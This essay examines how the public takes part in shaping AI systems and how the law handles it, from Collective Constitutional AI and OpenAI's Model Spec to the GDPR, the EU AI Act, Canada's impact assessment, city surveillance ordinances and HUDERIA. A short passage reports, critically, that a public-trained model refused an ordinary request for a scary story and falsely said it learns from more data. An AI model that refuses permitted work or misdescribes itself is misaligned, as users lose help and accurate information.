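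Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* what they believe was the first language model trained on principles from the public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They used a survey company to recruit a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the national population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the company's tools did not cover.

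Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends or family, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

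The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. Unlike the members of a mini-public, they never discussed the statements with one another.

The researchers had started with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped the idea that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything.

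To choose among the rest, they used software that grouped participants by how they had voted. It found two camps, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score was the share of one camp that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one camp is exactly twice as large, and two statements each have the support of 86 percent of participants overall. The first has 99 percent of the larger camp and 60 percent of the smaller, and the second has 86 and 85 percent:

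0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59

0.86 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

Only the second would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because the larger camp's votes alone could not get a statement accepted. But the scoring protects a minority only if the minority is large enough, and votes differently enough from everyone else, to form a camp. If ten participants used wheelchairs and all ten rejected a statement, the statement's score would barely change.

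Finally, the researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting 75 principles all had equal weight, although some surely mattered more to people than others.

### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. But it does not mention non-Western or less wealthy cultures, although Anthropic's list had four principles about not offending people from them and the researchers had put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the vote. A process that represents Americans well can still overlook people elsewhere who will use the same model.

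The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Test of language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

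The two human ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would pick Anthropic's version as more harmless about 53 percent of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The bias test uses questions that the text gives too little information to answer, to check whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model's advantage was comparatively large on disability, which fits its principle about disability.

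The public's principles did not make the model less capable, and they seem to have made it less biased. It is less certain that the bias fell because the public wrote the principles. An Anthropic employee could have written the same principle about disability, and the researchers did not train a third model on a staff-revised list for comparison.

They also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Some sample answers suggest that the public model applied principles in ways the participants did not intend. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", which its author may have meant as a rule against menacing machines. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other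 model wrote one. Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data, while the other explained that new experiences do not change it.

The public model did better when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked. It explained the evidence, whereas the other model answered that it had no view on such claims. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour in future, so they can catch a principle that works differently from what they intended.

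### What Anthropic has done since

The instructions promised participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The model they shaped was an experiment. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from the exercise, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, to the constitution for the commercial models it announced in March 2024. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in that constitution in May 2023. It added only one of the public's 75 principles, but about half of the public's ideas were already in its list.

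In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing it, but its announcement mentions no public vote or survey. The 2023 method would be hard to apply to such a document, because a vote on single sentences can't produce a connected argument.

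In December 2025, Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that nearly 81,000 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviews reached far beyond the United States, but they included only people who already used Claude and did not ask them to write rules. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company's research team on social effects turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour. Someone must still decide how Claude should change in response to a finding such as users' fear of losing their jobs.

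The other effort is a series of conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic writes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it hopes these "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains into Claude. In one session, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, which led researchers to test giving Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. The scholars influenced the research, although Anthropic chose whom to invite.

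### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a public document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI tried a full process, from collecting opinions to changing the document, and published the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the full process, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

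Each participant ranked four answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, which covered subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 percent. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

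OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher recognised from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But this manual method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

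OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Some proposals only clarified wording that already meant what participants wanted. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. Reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, whether the model could reliably work out a user's intent, and what was practical to deploy.

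Participants had no chance to consider these points. Someone who ranks answers to a single political request is not thinking about a campaign that sends a million such messages. OpenAI acknowledges this, and that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. The reviewers may well have been right to refuse some changes. But the company did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it could not learn whether its objections would have changed their minds.

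### How much do people disagree?

Both companies reported broad agreement. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes for and against are equal, and the median statement scored 0.25. However, few people would vote against an AI that is honest or respectful, just as nobody in Snohomish County opposed using AI only where it is the best solution. Statements that forced a choice won less support. The researchers had written one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither won enough support across the two camps.

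Researchers need to know who gave each rating to find out which people disagree about a model's answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants include samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. The dataset concentrates on value-laden topics and cultural controversies, where disagreement is most common, and raters received no guidelines on what a good answer is. A developer could use it to check whether any group strongly objects to answers with a high average rating.

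The company projects did not investigate this. Huang and colleagues chose not to break their results down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

People may also appear to agree because the answers they choose between are so alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that human preferences vary much more than the answers of many leading models. Suppose someone believes that adult children should put their parents' wishes first, but two answers about a career choice both recommend following your own dreams. That person can only pick the better-written one, and the developer learns nothing about their values. The paper found this problem even with values that divide people along familiar political lines.

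The remedy was to collect preferences between deliberately varied answers, which helped standard training methods learn a wider range of preferences. The dataset was the largest open multilingual collection of preferences when it came out in July 2025. OpenAI similarly wrote three of its four answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, though it still decided which opinions were realistic.

Better data on disagreement does not determine what a model should do by default. A company can let users adjust a model's behaviour, and OpenAI is considering several sets of defaults for people with different values. These options work for tone or political outlook, but they do not help a person with dwarfism who objects to the pictures that other people's image generators produce.

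### Closer to the point of use

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that communities can gain only limited power over a foundation model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". They assessed existing efforts using Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation. Projects that turn public input into rules, including Collective Constitutional AI, went somewhat beyond consultation in who took part and why. But they were still consultation in what people could decide, because participants had no say over the training data, the permitted uses or whether to deploy the model.

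Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for this ceiling on participation. The first is that a few wealthy organisations control the models and have little incentive to share that control, especially if the law does not hold them responsible for harm the models later cause. The second is that a model meant for everyone has to be discussed in general terms. A high-school teacher may struggle to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions", but can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in a particular classroom.

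They therefore propose adding two layers above the foundation. In the middle layer, organisations in one field, such as health care or journalism, share data, tests and rules. In the top layer, the people affected by a particular application help decide whether and how to use it.

One of their examples is software that transcribes medical appointments. Patient groups from different communities could pool recordings of their accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech recogniser, and list the risks to check. A hospital and its patients would then decide whether they wanted the software. They could rely on the shared tests, so no hospital would have to record every dialect itself.

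This would make participation earlier and easier, because the patients would be discussing a tool they could picture while they were still free to refuse it. But Suresh and colleagues' three cases are hypothetical. The closest real parallel is Te Hiku Media, whose community decided far more about its speech tools than the 1,002 Americans did about their model. Te Hiku built its tools from its own archive, however, while a hospital that adapts a company's model takes on any biases the model already has.

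The evidence from Collective Constitutional AI is mixed. The refused horror story and the missing principle on non-Western cultures are the sort of failures that Suresh and colleagues would expect from general rules. The disability principle is a counterexample, because people proposed it without any application in mind and it reached a commercial model that many organisations build on. Disability groups working one application at a time would have had to argue for it each time.

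Some decisions can't be left to the upper layers. A hospital's patients can turn down a transcription tool, but they have no influence over a campaign that uses the same model to manipulate voters. Only the model's developer can set a limit that applies to both uses.

### Did the answers bind the companies?

Neither company had to follow the public's input. Staff wrote the opening statements or chose the prompts, then decided what to adopt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change and that a group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI lists its collective alignment work among the ways it gets public feedback.

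*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, criticises Anthropic for determining the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. It argues that a document as thorough as Claude's constitution appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. An article in Lawfare describes the constitution as more open to outside review than other companies' unpublished instructions, but leaves unresolved whether reviewers will ever have the authority to amend it.

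One reason not to make such exercises binding is that a thousand recruits have no authority to decide for everyone else. Another is that Anthropic would have lost its four principles on other cultures if it had adopted the Americans' list in full. A company could still promise in advance to answer every proposal and give its reasons, as The Herald expected Snohomish County's council to do. OpenAI did part of this in 2025 by publishing proposals it had adopted and others it had not.

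Such a promise would also have to cover later versions. Anthropic replaced its list of principles less than two years after adding the one on disability. OpenAI also revised its document in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organised around five values.

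## What do laws require before a system is used?

Anthropic and OpenAI could decide whether to consult the public and what to do with the answers. Public bodies, employers and banks often have less freedom, because laws require them to take certain steps before they use a system that could harm people's rights. The weakest duty is to publish something, such as a notice that the system exists. A duty to assess requires the organisation to study the likely effects and write them down, and a duty to consult requires it to ask people for their views. A duty to obtain approval means it can't go ahead until somebody else agrees.

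| Duty | Examples | Who decides whether to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or inform | Notices to workers under the EU's AI Act | The organisation |
| Assess | The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment; Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The organisation, though Canada's riskiest systems need a higher authority's approval |
| Consult | The EU's data protection law, "where appropriate"; US federal agency rules | The organisation |
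| Obtain approval | Seattle's surveillance ordinance; German works councils' rights | The city council; the employer and works council jointly |

An organisation can meet the first two duties without speaking to anyone the system will affect. A duty to consult requires it to ask for people's views, but not to act on them.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers the use of personal data by companies and public bodies. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the effects on people "prior to the processing" if its plans are likely to put their rights at high risk. The article lists three cases in particular: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as criminal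 records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A city that wanted to use a program to decide who gets welfare benefits would fall under the first case.

Paragraph 9 adds a duty to consult: "Where appropriate, the controller shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, and data subjects are the people the data is about. "Shall" makes the duty binding, but "where appropriate" lets the controller judge whether it applies. The controller may protect commercial or public interests and the security of its system. For instance, a welfare office could argue that explaining its fraud detector to claimants would help some of them evade it.

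In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities advised controllers to record their reasons if they do not seek people's views, or if their final decision differs from those views. This makes it harder to skip consultation without considering it. But the GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, so people who were not consulted will seldom see the reasons.

Data subjects are also a narrower group than the affected community. In the earlier example of a dialect with 1,000 speakers, the 50 who recorded themselves are the data subjects when a company trains its speech recogniser. The other 950 become data subjects only when someone runs the finished recogniser on their calls.

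In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) with a separate section for the views of data subjects or their representatives. If that section were left blank, an inspector would at least see that nobody had asked for those views. The form ends with a decision to approve the plan, approve it with conditions, reject it or refer it to the supervisory authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template*. The law firm Matheson notes in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that the form is voluntary for now, though a pending reform of EU digital law could make a standard one compulsory.

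### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. The assessment must cover:

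- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's agreement or to consult the affected groups.

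Recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that deployers, "where appropriate", "could involve" representatives of the groups likely to be affected, along with independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and help courts to interpret it, but they do not create duties, so a deployer can ignore this suggestion without breaking a rule.

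Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, checked whether the rest of the law follows this pattern. They read all 180 recitals and found twelve that suggest some kind of participation between providers or deployers and the people who use a system or are subject to it. Eight suggest informing people, and five suggest consulting or involving them. None mentions collaboration or handing over power. They then compared the recitals with the related articles and found that most of the suggestions to inform had become binding, but the suggestions to consult had not. For example, an employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them.

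The AI Act's clearest support for early involvement is in Article 95, the only article that names stakeholder participation. It covers codes of conduct, which may include "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in designing AI systems, an earlier stage than anything in Article 27. But under Recital 165, organisations should be encouraged to apply the codes' additional requirements "on a voluntary basis".

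Ullstein and colleagues also argue that organisations would find some binding duties easier to meet if they involved the people affected. A deployer has to list specific harms, and an official who has never claimed benefits may not know what happens to a family when a payment stops for three weeks. Providers have to use data that suits the place where the system will be used, and local people can point out what is missing from it. These are good practical reasons to involve people, but a deployer can still list the harms from its own knowledge, and the researchers analysed the text of the law rather than what companies do.

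Human rights bodies want regulators to close this gap. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, has called for "meaningful stakeholder engagement" throughout the assessment and for assessments that cover a system's whole life. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27* (2025) recommends that deployers address the concerns participants raise, explain their decisions, and always keep the option of not deploying the system. The Council of Europe's assessment method includes steps for engaging affected people, but using it is voluntary.

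### When Article 27 takes effect

Deployers do not yet have to carry out these assessments. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). One reason the EU gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by then had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

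The rules will generally cover systems already on the market or in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a city starts using a program in November 2027 to score benefit applications and does not change its design, it could run the program for more than two and a half years before this deadline. An assessment in 2030 might still lead to changes, but it would come after the city had started using the program, whereas Article 27 requires an assessment "prior to deploying" it.

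The amendments also let deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets one of the duties in Article 27. A city could reuse its GDPR assessment whether it had consulted claimants or decided that consultation was not appropriate. In the meantime, the GDPR continues to apply, and its conditional duty to consult is stronger than any consultation provision in Article 27.

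### Canada's points system

Canada's federal assessment produces a score. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees the government's administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and has revised it several times. It covers software that federal departments use to make or help make administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or benefits. It does not bind companies or provincial governments.

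A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment "prior to the production" of a system, which means before live use, and publish the results. The government's guidance also recommends an assessment at the start of the design phase, when it could still influence the system's purpose. Under the guidance, the later assessment is a check that the answers still describe what the team has built.

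The assessment is an online questionnaire with about 100 questions. Most concern risk, such as whether the system's decisions affect people's freedom, health or income, how easily officials could reverse them, and where the data comes from. Each answer earns points, and the total as a share of the maximum puts the system on one of four levels. The 2023 version of the directive attached these requirements to them:

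| Level | Share of maximum score | Who makes the final decision about a person | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system may | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system may | None |
| III | 51–75% | A human must | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A human must | The Treasury Board |

The remaining questions concern safeguards, and they can lower the score. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards, the questionnaire takes 15 percent off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 55 percent on risk, which puts it on level III. With enough safeguards, its final score is

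55 × 0.85 = 46.75

This puts it on level II, where the system may make decisions without a human and needs no special approval. A system that scores 60 percent would stay on level III, because 60 × 0.85 = 51.

Consultation is one of the safeguards. The questionnaire covers consultation with colleagues, such as legal and privacy staff, and with outside groups, such as civil society organisations. A department earns points for consulting them, whatever they said and whether or not anything changed as a result. It still gets the reduction if it misses up to a fifth of the safeguard points, so better record-keeping, for example, can make up for some missing consultation.

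The directive's stronger requirements give power to people inside government. A level IV system needs the agreement of ministers, who may well refuse it, but the visa applicants it will assess cannot. Publication does help outsiders, because journalists and advocacy groups can read a department's answers and challenge them. It helps less if the department publishes just before launch, which the directive allows.

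### US federal agencies

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies had to "consult affected communities, including underserved communities" on the design, development and use of systems that affect people's rights, such as those that help decide who gets benefits. They were also to use the feedback in their decisions, and were not supposed to use a system if the feedback led them to conclude that it would do more harm than good. No other duty to consult described here came as close to early involvement. However, each agency judged the harm itself, and its chief AI officer could waive requirements for a particular system.

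The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept a number of its safeguards, including impact assessments and human oversight. The two versions name different people in their headings on consultation:

- 2024: "Consult and incorporate feedback from affected communities and the public"
- 2025: "Consult and incorporate feedback from end users and the public"

When an agency uses software to flag benefit claims for investigation, the end user is normally the caseworker who reads the flags. The claimant is affected by the software but does not use it, a distinction that value sensitive design was meant to bring to designers' attention. Claimants can still comment as members of the public. But an agency that held sessions with its caseworkers and invited general comments online could reasonably say it had followed the 2025 wording, even if it had heard from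 no claimants.

The first memorandum lasted about a year, which is too short to judge what its duty to consult achieved. Both memoranda were White House instructions to agencies, so a new administration could replace them without Congress. A statute would be harder to undo. Ullstein and colleagues point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in June 2025, which would require developers to "meaningfully consult" stakeholders when assessing their algorithms, including through participatory design.

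### City councils and surveillance technology

Seattle's police department acquired two drones with a federal grant before most of the city council knew about them. After protests, the mayor ended the program in 2013, and the council passed a law requiring its approval for surveillance equipment. A stronger ordinance followed in 2017. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology must now write an impact report, hold at least one public meeting and collect comments. A working group drawn largely from organisations that represent heavily surveilled communities then reviews the effects on privacy and civil liberties. The department may acquire the technology only if the council then votes to approve it.

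This timing lets the city refuse a system before spending money on it. About two dozen American cities and counties have passed similar laws, many based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union. But elected councillors make the decision, and the working group, which is closer to the people under surveillance, can only advise them.

City councils have approved surveillance systems that their advisory groups opposed. In October 2024 Seattle's council authorised police cameras in several neighbourhoods and software that combines camera feeds with other police data, although the working group had advised against both. In San Diego, which has a similar ordinance, the council approved a plan for streetlight cameras and license plate readers in 2023, although the privacy advisory board had recommended rejecting it.

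Nashville's council must approve surveillance technology. In December 2024, a proposal to expand the police department's use of Fusus, a platform that would have given officers access to private businesses' cameras, fell one vote short of the majority needed. Most of those who voted were in favour, and the police could have gone ahead if the law had only required them to consult.

These cases show that councils can use the power and often choose not to, but not how much difference the ordinances make overall. Police departments may drop proposals they expect the council to reject, or add stricter limits to win votes, and neither would appear in a count of rejected technologies. The definition of surveillance also limits which systems come before councils. A program that sorts benefit claims may affect more people than a new camera, but a department could argue that the program isn't surveillance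 because it doesn't watch anyone.

### Works councils in Germany

German employees have a more direct kind of veto. In workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", which means the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing one. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore delay a system and bargain over it, but the committee may decide against it.

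The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to monitor" as covering any system capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. This includes much ordinary office software, because most of it records who did what and when.

In one case, a German Red Cross blood donation service set up a Facebook page where donors could post public comments. Some donors complained about staff, and the works council objected that the employer had never sought its agreement. In 2016, after the page had been running for some time, the court ruled that the employer needed the works council's agreement to offer public visitor posts, the one feature that exposed employees to monitoring. The court did not require the service to close the whole page.

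This right also has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from allowing ChatGPT at work. Employees used ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts, so the employer could not monitor their use and section 87's rule on technical devices did not apply. The works council's concerns about effects on jobs or the quality of work could not bring ChatGPT under that rule.

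Parliament strengthened works councils' position on AI in 2021. Employers must now tell the councils about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss the plans with them early enough for objections to influence them. A works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI may also call in an expert at the employer's expense, which partly answers the objection that ordinary people don't know enough to decide.

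Court rulings are a poor guide to how often bargaining changes a system, because most bargaining ends in a company agreement that outsiders never read, and only disputes the two sides fail to settle reach a judge. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council, and a works council represents only the workforce. At a company that scores loan applicants, it could bargain over a program that records how fast the staff work, but this right would give it no say in how the company scores applicants.

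### Do assessments come too late?

One objection to impact assessments is that they come after most of the important choices have been made. Under Article 27, for example, the deployer does the assessment, but the provider has usually chosen the objective and the training data months or years before. A city that buys a finished program to score benefit applications can change how its staff use the scores, but it probably can't have the program retrained if claimants think the data misrepresents them.

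Under the AI Act, providers must manage risks and check their data for bias and gaps during development. Ullstein and colleagues see openings for participation at each of these stages, but the Act's articles do not require it. A recital on risk management suggests involving experts and external stakeholders "when relevant". Providers therefore have no clear duty to consult, although they have the best chance of changing the system. Deployers must consider specific groups, but they can change very little about the system they receive.

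AWO (2023), a data rights agency, argued in a legal opinion on the draft AI Act that providers can't fully assess how their systems will threaten people's rights once customers are using them. This is a good reason to require a later assessment as well. The same scoring program may do little harm in an office where caseworkers check every result, and a lot in one where they have two minutes per case. The provider would have to guess at that problem in its own assessment, because only the second office's staff and claimants could describe it.

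An assessment can also come too late if the deployer has already signed a contract. Before it buys anything, a city can still reject the program, choose another one or hire more caseworkers. Once it has paid for a three-year licence and transferred its records, the assessment is more likely to end in a list of precautions. Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, so a deployer can comply either before or after buying. Seattle's ordinance sets the deadline at acquisition, when the council can still reject the program or choose an alternative.

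A public body gains more from consulting people early if it builds its own system. Amsterdam could still change its welfare algorithm when it consulted benefit claimants, because the city was developing it. Cities that buy software could get some of the same freedom by asking claimants what they need before inviting bids, then writing the answers into the contract. The GDPR's wording leaves room for this, since the duty is to seek people's views on "the intended processing", which a city plans well before it has a supplier.

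## How do the toolkits work, and what do they leave out?

A city that has to assess an AI system still needs to work out whom to contact, what to ask them and how to use the answers, and toolkits offer help with this. A typical toolkit contains questions for the project team, the order in which to work through them, and templates such as a risk table, consent form or meeting script.

Few toolkits have legal force. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is compulsory, but the European data protection authorities' template and the four toolkits described in most detail below are voluntary. A law or a contract could require a team to use one, but completing it would not prove that a project is lawful.

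The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the nonprofit European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), concentrates on how to involve people. The *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, offers materials for assessing a system together with community groups. The engineering association IEEE published standard 7000 in 2021 to help teams turn ethical values into system requirements.

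| Toolkit | When it starts | What the team produces | Can the answer be "do not build"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Before development, with reviews until the system retires | A risk assessment and a mitigation plan | Yes, at a set point early on |
| Framework for Meaningful Engagement | While the team is defining the problem | A record of which suggestions it accepted or refused, and why | Yes, if the team makes this one of the purposes |
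| Data & Society's toolkit | Before deployment | A report on the engagement, ideally public | Teams can explore alternatives, but the focus is on fixing problems before launch |
| IEEE 7000 | At the concept stage | A register of values and the requirements that follow from them | Managers can stop, but the focus is on designing the system well |

### HUDERIA

HUDERIA has four parts. The first is a risk analysis, in which the team describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it may affect. The team can draw on 34 questions about the system's setting, design and deployment, such as whether the data contains old patterns of discrimination or whether someone could reuse the system for another purpose. The team then maps possible harms using a list of 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law.

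The team judges each harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. HUDERIA has no set formula for combining these, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same system.

The team then answers the "zero questions", which include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the available data is good enough, and whether the system would affect different groups equitably. If the risks outweigh the benefits, the team can decide not to build the system. It can also skip the remaining parts if the system is unlikely to do much harm.

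The second part is stakeholder engagement. The team identifies the people who are most at risk and have the least influence, and considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice. It then sets objectives, chooses a method and holds the sessions. In the third part, the team examines the harms again in more depth, and in the fourth it plans what to do about them. The best option is to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, to compensate them. The team repeats the process when the system or its surroundings change.

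Stakeholder engagement is optional in HUDERIA. A 2022 Council of Europe outline "would require some form of stakeholder engagement" for systems likely to pose significant risks, but under the adopted text, teams decide "whether to run this step". States that join the Council's AI treaty must manage risks to human rights, though they do not have to use HUDERIA to do it.

The usual order also limits what outsiders can influence, because a team normally decides whether the system should exist before hearing from anyone the system will affect. HUDERIA allows teams to change this order. They can also return to the zero questions when they plan their safeguards, but by then they have more invested in the project. In the April 2026 edition, the lists of risk factors were ready, but the detailed materials on engagement were still to come.

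### An invented project: ranking homes for inspection

Suppose a city has 40,000 rented homes and enough inspectors to visit 2,000 a year. At present, they mostly follow up tenants' complaints. The city wants a model that ranks every home by how likely it is to contain a serious hazard, such as faulty wiring. It plans to train the model on five years of complaints that inspectors upheld. A team working through HUDERIA might make these entries:

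| Part of HUDERIA | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The model will affect tenants, including children and people without a written lease, as well as landlords and inspectors. |
| Risk factor: bias in the data | Tenants who fear eviction or speak little English seldom complain, so the records miss many hazards in their homes. |
| Risk factor: reuse | Immigration officials might ask for the list. |
| Areas of concern | Physical integrity, privacy, equality, property, health and children |
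| Zero questions | Would inspectors find as many hazards by starting with the oldest buildings? Nobody knows, so test this before building a model. |
| Engagement | Meet a tenants' union and a migrant advice centre. Tenants say they are afraid that a failed inspection will cost them their home. |
| Harm 1: inspectors miss a dangerous home | Someone could die, which is irreversible. This is most likely among tenants who don't complain. |
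| Harm 2: the city closes a home and the tenants have nowhere to go | Serious, and hard to reverse if the family has to leave the area. |
| Mitigation plan | Avoid harm 1 by replacing the complaint data. Reduce harm 2 by arranging temporary housing before closing a home. Do not share the list with other agencies. |

The training data is the main design choice that changes. Suppose the city has two districts, each with 20,000 rented homes, of which 2,000 are dangerous. Tenants complained about 1,200 of the dangerous homes in the first district but only 300 in the second. The complaint records make the first district look four times as dangerous as the second, although the true rate is 10 percent in both. A model trained on these records would send most of the inspectors to the first district.

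The city inspects 300 randomly chosen homes in each district before it trains anything. It should find about 30 dangerous homes in each. The model can then learn what dangerous homes have in common, such as age or type of heating, instead of learning who complains. The sample takes 600 visits, almost a third of a year's inspections, and some of those visits would have found more hazards if inspectors had followed up complaints. The sample also helps to answer the zero question. If the age of a building predicts hazards about as well as the model does, the city can use a simple list and drop the project.

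A good statistician might have spotted the gap in the complaint records without meeting any tenants, because one of HUDERIA's questions is whether the data represents the people affected. But the fear of losing a home does not appear in inspection records, and a better model would make the problem worse by finding more homes that the city has to close. A team that skipped the optional engagement could have fixed the data and still made families homeless.

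### Toolkits for engagement and engineering

ECNL wrote its framework with SocietyInside, an organisation that works on public engagement, after consulting more than 300 people and groups. A team using it first agrees on a purpose with the people it wants to involve, which must go beyond the team's own interests. The team then lists the obstacles and decides whom to involve, when and how. One tool is a set of six tests for finding stakeholders, with questions such as who cannot easily avoid being affected. Finally, the team acts on what it has heard, reports back to participants and gives its reasons for any suggestions it rejected.

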